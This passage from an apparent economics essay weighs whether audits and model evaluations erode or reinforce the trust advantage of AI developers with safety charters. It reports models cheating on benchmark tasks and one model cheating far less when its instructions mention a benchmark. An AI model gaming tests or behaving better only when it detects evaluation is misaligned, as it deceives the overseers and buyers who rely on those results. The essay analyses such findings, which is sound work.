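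The ratings also include differences between models that a buyer would miss by knowing only which companies were constrained. Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Astra and Fable 5.2 both come from constrained developers, yet Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often. If Google improves its next model, the rating can change within days without any change to Google's charter.

### Why the ranking cannot show an effect of legal form

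The seven models with the lowest cheating rates in the table all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so someone who believes in the constraints could instead argue that governance may have made these companies more careful.

But models from one company share its staff, methods and money, so Gray Swan's 20 models provide far fewer than 20 independent tests of legal form. The comparison of child care in four states had the same weakness, because only one state had lax rules. InternetUA's report mentions seven developers. If every order were equally likely, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the first two places one time in 21. Three of the seven make models that anyone can download, which may be a different kind of product. Without those three, the chance is one in six.

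Even a much less likely result could not show which shared feature was responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic also have strong models and large research budgets, and both have put a lot of effort into safety. Any of these could produce the same ranking even if both companies had ordinary charters.

The ranking also depends on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports earlier results from the British government's testers, who ran each model 475 times on cyber tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent of runs, compared with 11.4 to 14.1 per cent for three OpenAI models. The gap between Opus 4.7 and the best of the OpenAI models was about 11 runs out of 475, small enough to be due to chance. The two sets of results cover different models and different tasks, and neither is enough to judge the companies by.

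A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. In a quick and tentative experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Fable 5.2's cheating on one task fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour.

### When an audit makes the charter more believable

In the cases so far, the hospital can rely on an evaluation instead of the charter. An audit could also examine the charter itself, and the argument that verification reinforces the advantage of constrained developers is strongest here. In the model with the cut-off m*, buyers already know how the legal form changes a founder's behaviour, so verification can only reduce what they must take on trust. Buyers of AI do not know whether a trust or a foundation changes anything, and an audit of the charter could help them find out.

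Suppose the hospital would pay an extra $100,000 a year for a model from a company that it knew would put safety first under pressure. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a constrained developer's charter will make the developer do this, it will pay that developer an extra $30,000 a year.

Evaluations now settle 40 per cent of the hospital's worries, and certainty about the rest is worth only $60,000. If the hospital's opinion of the charter stays the same, the advantage falls to $18,000. But suppose an auditor reads the minutes and reports that the directors once gave up a very profitable launch because the safety committee objected. If that raises the hospital's confidence in the charter to 80 per cent, the advantage rises to $48,000. The audit more than offsets the loss from the evaluations if it raises that confidence above 50 per cent. If the auditor instead found that nobody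 had ever questioned a launch, confidence might fall to 10 per cent and the advantage to $6,000.

An auditor could answer some questions about constrained AI developers. Years before the share sale, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the agreement governing the trust was still private in early October 2026. An auditor with access to the agreement could say who can change it and whether they have tried to. At OpenAI, an auditor could check whether the safety committee had ever used its power to halt a release, and whether anyone on the foundation's board had disagreed with the company's management.

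Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, comes close to this argument in the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). She writes that Anthropic has made progress towards its charter but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report offers evidence, but Anthropic chose the definition of success. An outside auditor using that definition could confirm that the evidence was accurate without showing that the definition was demanding.

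A company selling shares also has reason to tell investors that safety will cost them little, while its customers would like to hear that it will pay whatever safety costs. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's filing played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to avoid them. An audit of past decisions would give investors and customers the same information.

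### Passing more cheaply and revealing more

A constrained developer might also spend less to pass an audit. If it already runs most of the tests an auditor wants, and a rival would have to build a testing team, meeting the same standard costs the rival more. This is an inference, and the saving may come from a company's size or habits rather than its legal constraints. Google, for example, can easily afford a testing team, though its legal form gives shareholders more say than a constrained developer's does.

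In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, an expensive audit favours nonprofits because the fee comes out of money that their founders can enjoy only as perquisites. That argument does not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose shareholders bear the full cost of any fee.

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the two companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a promise to host evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, although it would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide agreement. If constrained developers kept disclosing more than others, buyers could learn to treat openness as a sign that the constraint works.

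Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have also promised independent audits under the White House accord, so a promise to accept one no longer sets a constrained developer apart. How it handles bad findings might. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible if publication would help an attacker, but customers may then read about a problem only after the company has dealt with it. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

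Buyers will also ask who the evaluators are. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI risk. He points to an evaluator whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

Transluce is a difficult case for the reinforcement argument. Employees of the two constrained developers supplied 38 per cent of its revenue in 2025. It took no money from the companies themselves, had carried out no paid evaluations, and refuses funding that would give a donor control over its findings. Donors who work at Anthropic may well want it to evaluate their employer strictly. But praise from Transluce would probably not change the mind of a customer who already distrusted Anthropic.

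Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science lags behind the talk of verifying and auditing. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a benchmark may have learned only to do well on benchmarks. Cotra does not defend charters, but if she is right, evaluations will leave much unverifiable for some time, and it will still matter who makes the decisions. The same lack of methods would make it hard to show that constrained developers make better decisions.

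### Safety that protects other people

Both arguments assume that customers want the safety that a charter promises. The hospital has good reason to pay for a model that keeps patients' details private, but much less reason to pay for a company's refusal to release a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

Suppose holding back one model would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over 100 million people, or $10 each. Even if the hospital counted the benefit to all 5,000 of its staff, their combined share would be $50,000, or 1/20,000 of the total. A rival that released its model and cut its price by slightly more than $50,000 could win the hospital's business. Savings banks had a similar problem once deposits were insured, because their extra caution then mainly protected the insurer.

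Investors are in the same position as customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

On matters like these, most of the benefit goes to strangers, so the hospital is more like the donor to Oxfam than like the daughter. A constrained developer may then have no trust advantage among customers that verification could remove, but its constraint could still protect the public. Governments and employees are more likely than customers to care about that protection.

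### Signs of erosion and reinforcement

Market share will be hard to interpret because new models change the ranking from month to month. Other signs would distinguish the two accounts better. They follow from the arguments above, but no source lists them.

| What to watch | If verification erodes the advantage | If verification reinforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of equally rated models | Buyers stop paying extra for one from a constrained developer | Buyers pay more once auditors have examined the constraint |
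| Questions that large buyers ask before signing | Test results and security only | Also who elects the directors and who can stop a launch |
| A developer weakens its constraint while its models stay the same | Few customers or employees react | Some leave or ask for better terms |
| The legal form of new AI companies | Fewer founders give up control to a trust or foundation | More founders do, and they invite auditors to examine it |
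| Launches that fail a safety test | Audits bring both kinds of developer to the same standard | Constrained developers hold back more often, and audits make this visible |

The third sign is the most useful because it comes closest to isolating the effect of legal form. It could appear if the OpenAI Foundation gave up its special stock, or if Anthropic's founders and employees overruled the trust. Customers would need to hear about the change and have a comparable model to switch to. They might also not react because they had never cared about the constraint, so researchers need to know how much customers valued it beforehand.

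A wave of new public benefit corporations might also be weak evidence of what buyers trust, because founders could copy Anthropic's structure to protect themselves from shareholders. That structure gives Anthropic's founders most of the general vote and gives the trust control of most of the board. It would be better evidence if founders gave real power to outsiders and kept no special share of their own.

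Researchers could start recording prices and the questions buyers ask now, before independent audits become common. Otherwise they will lack a baseline, as they do for nursing homes before star ratings were introduced.
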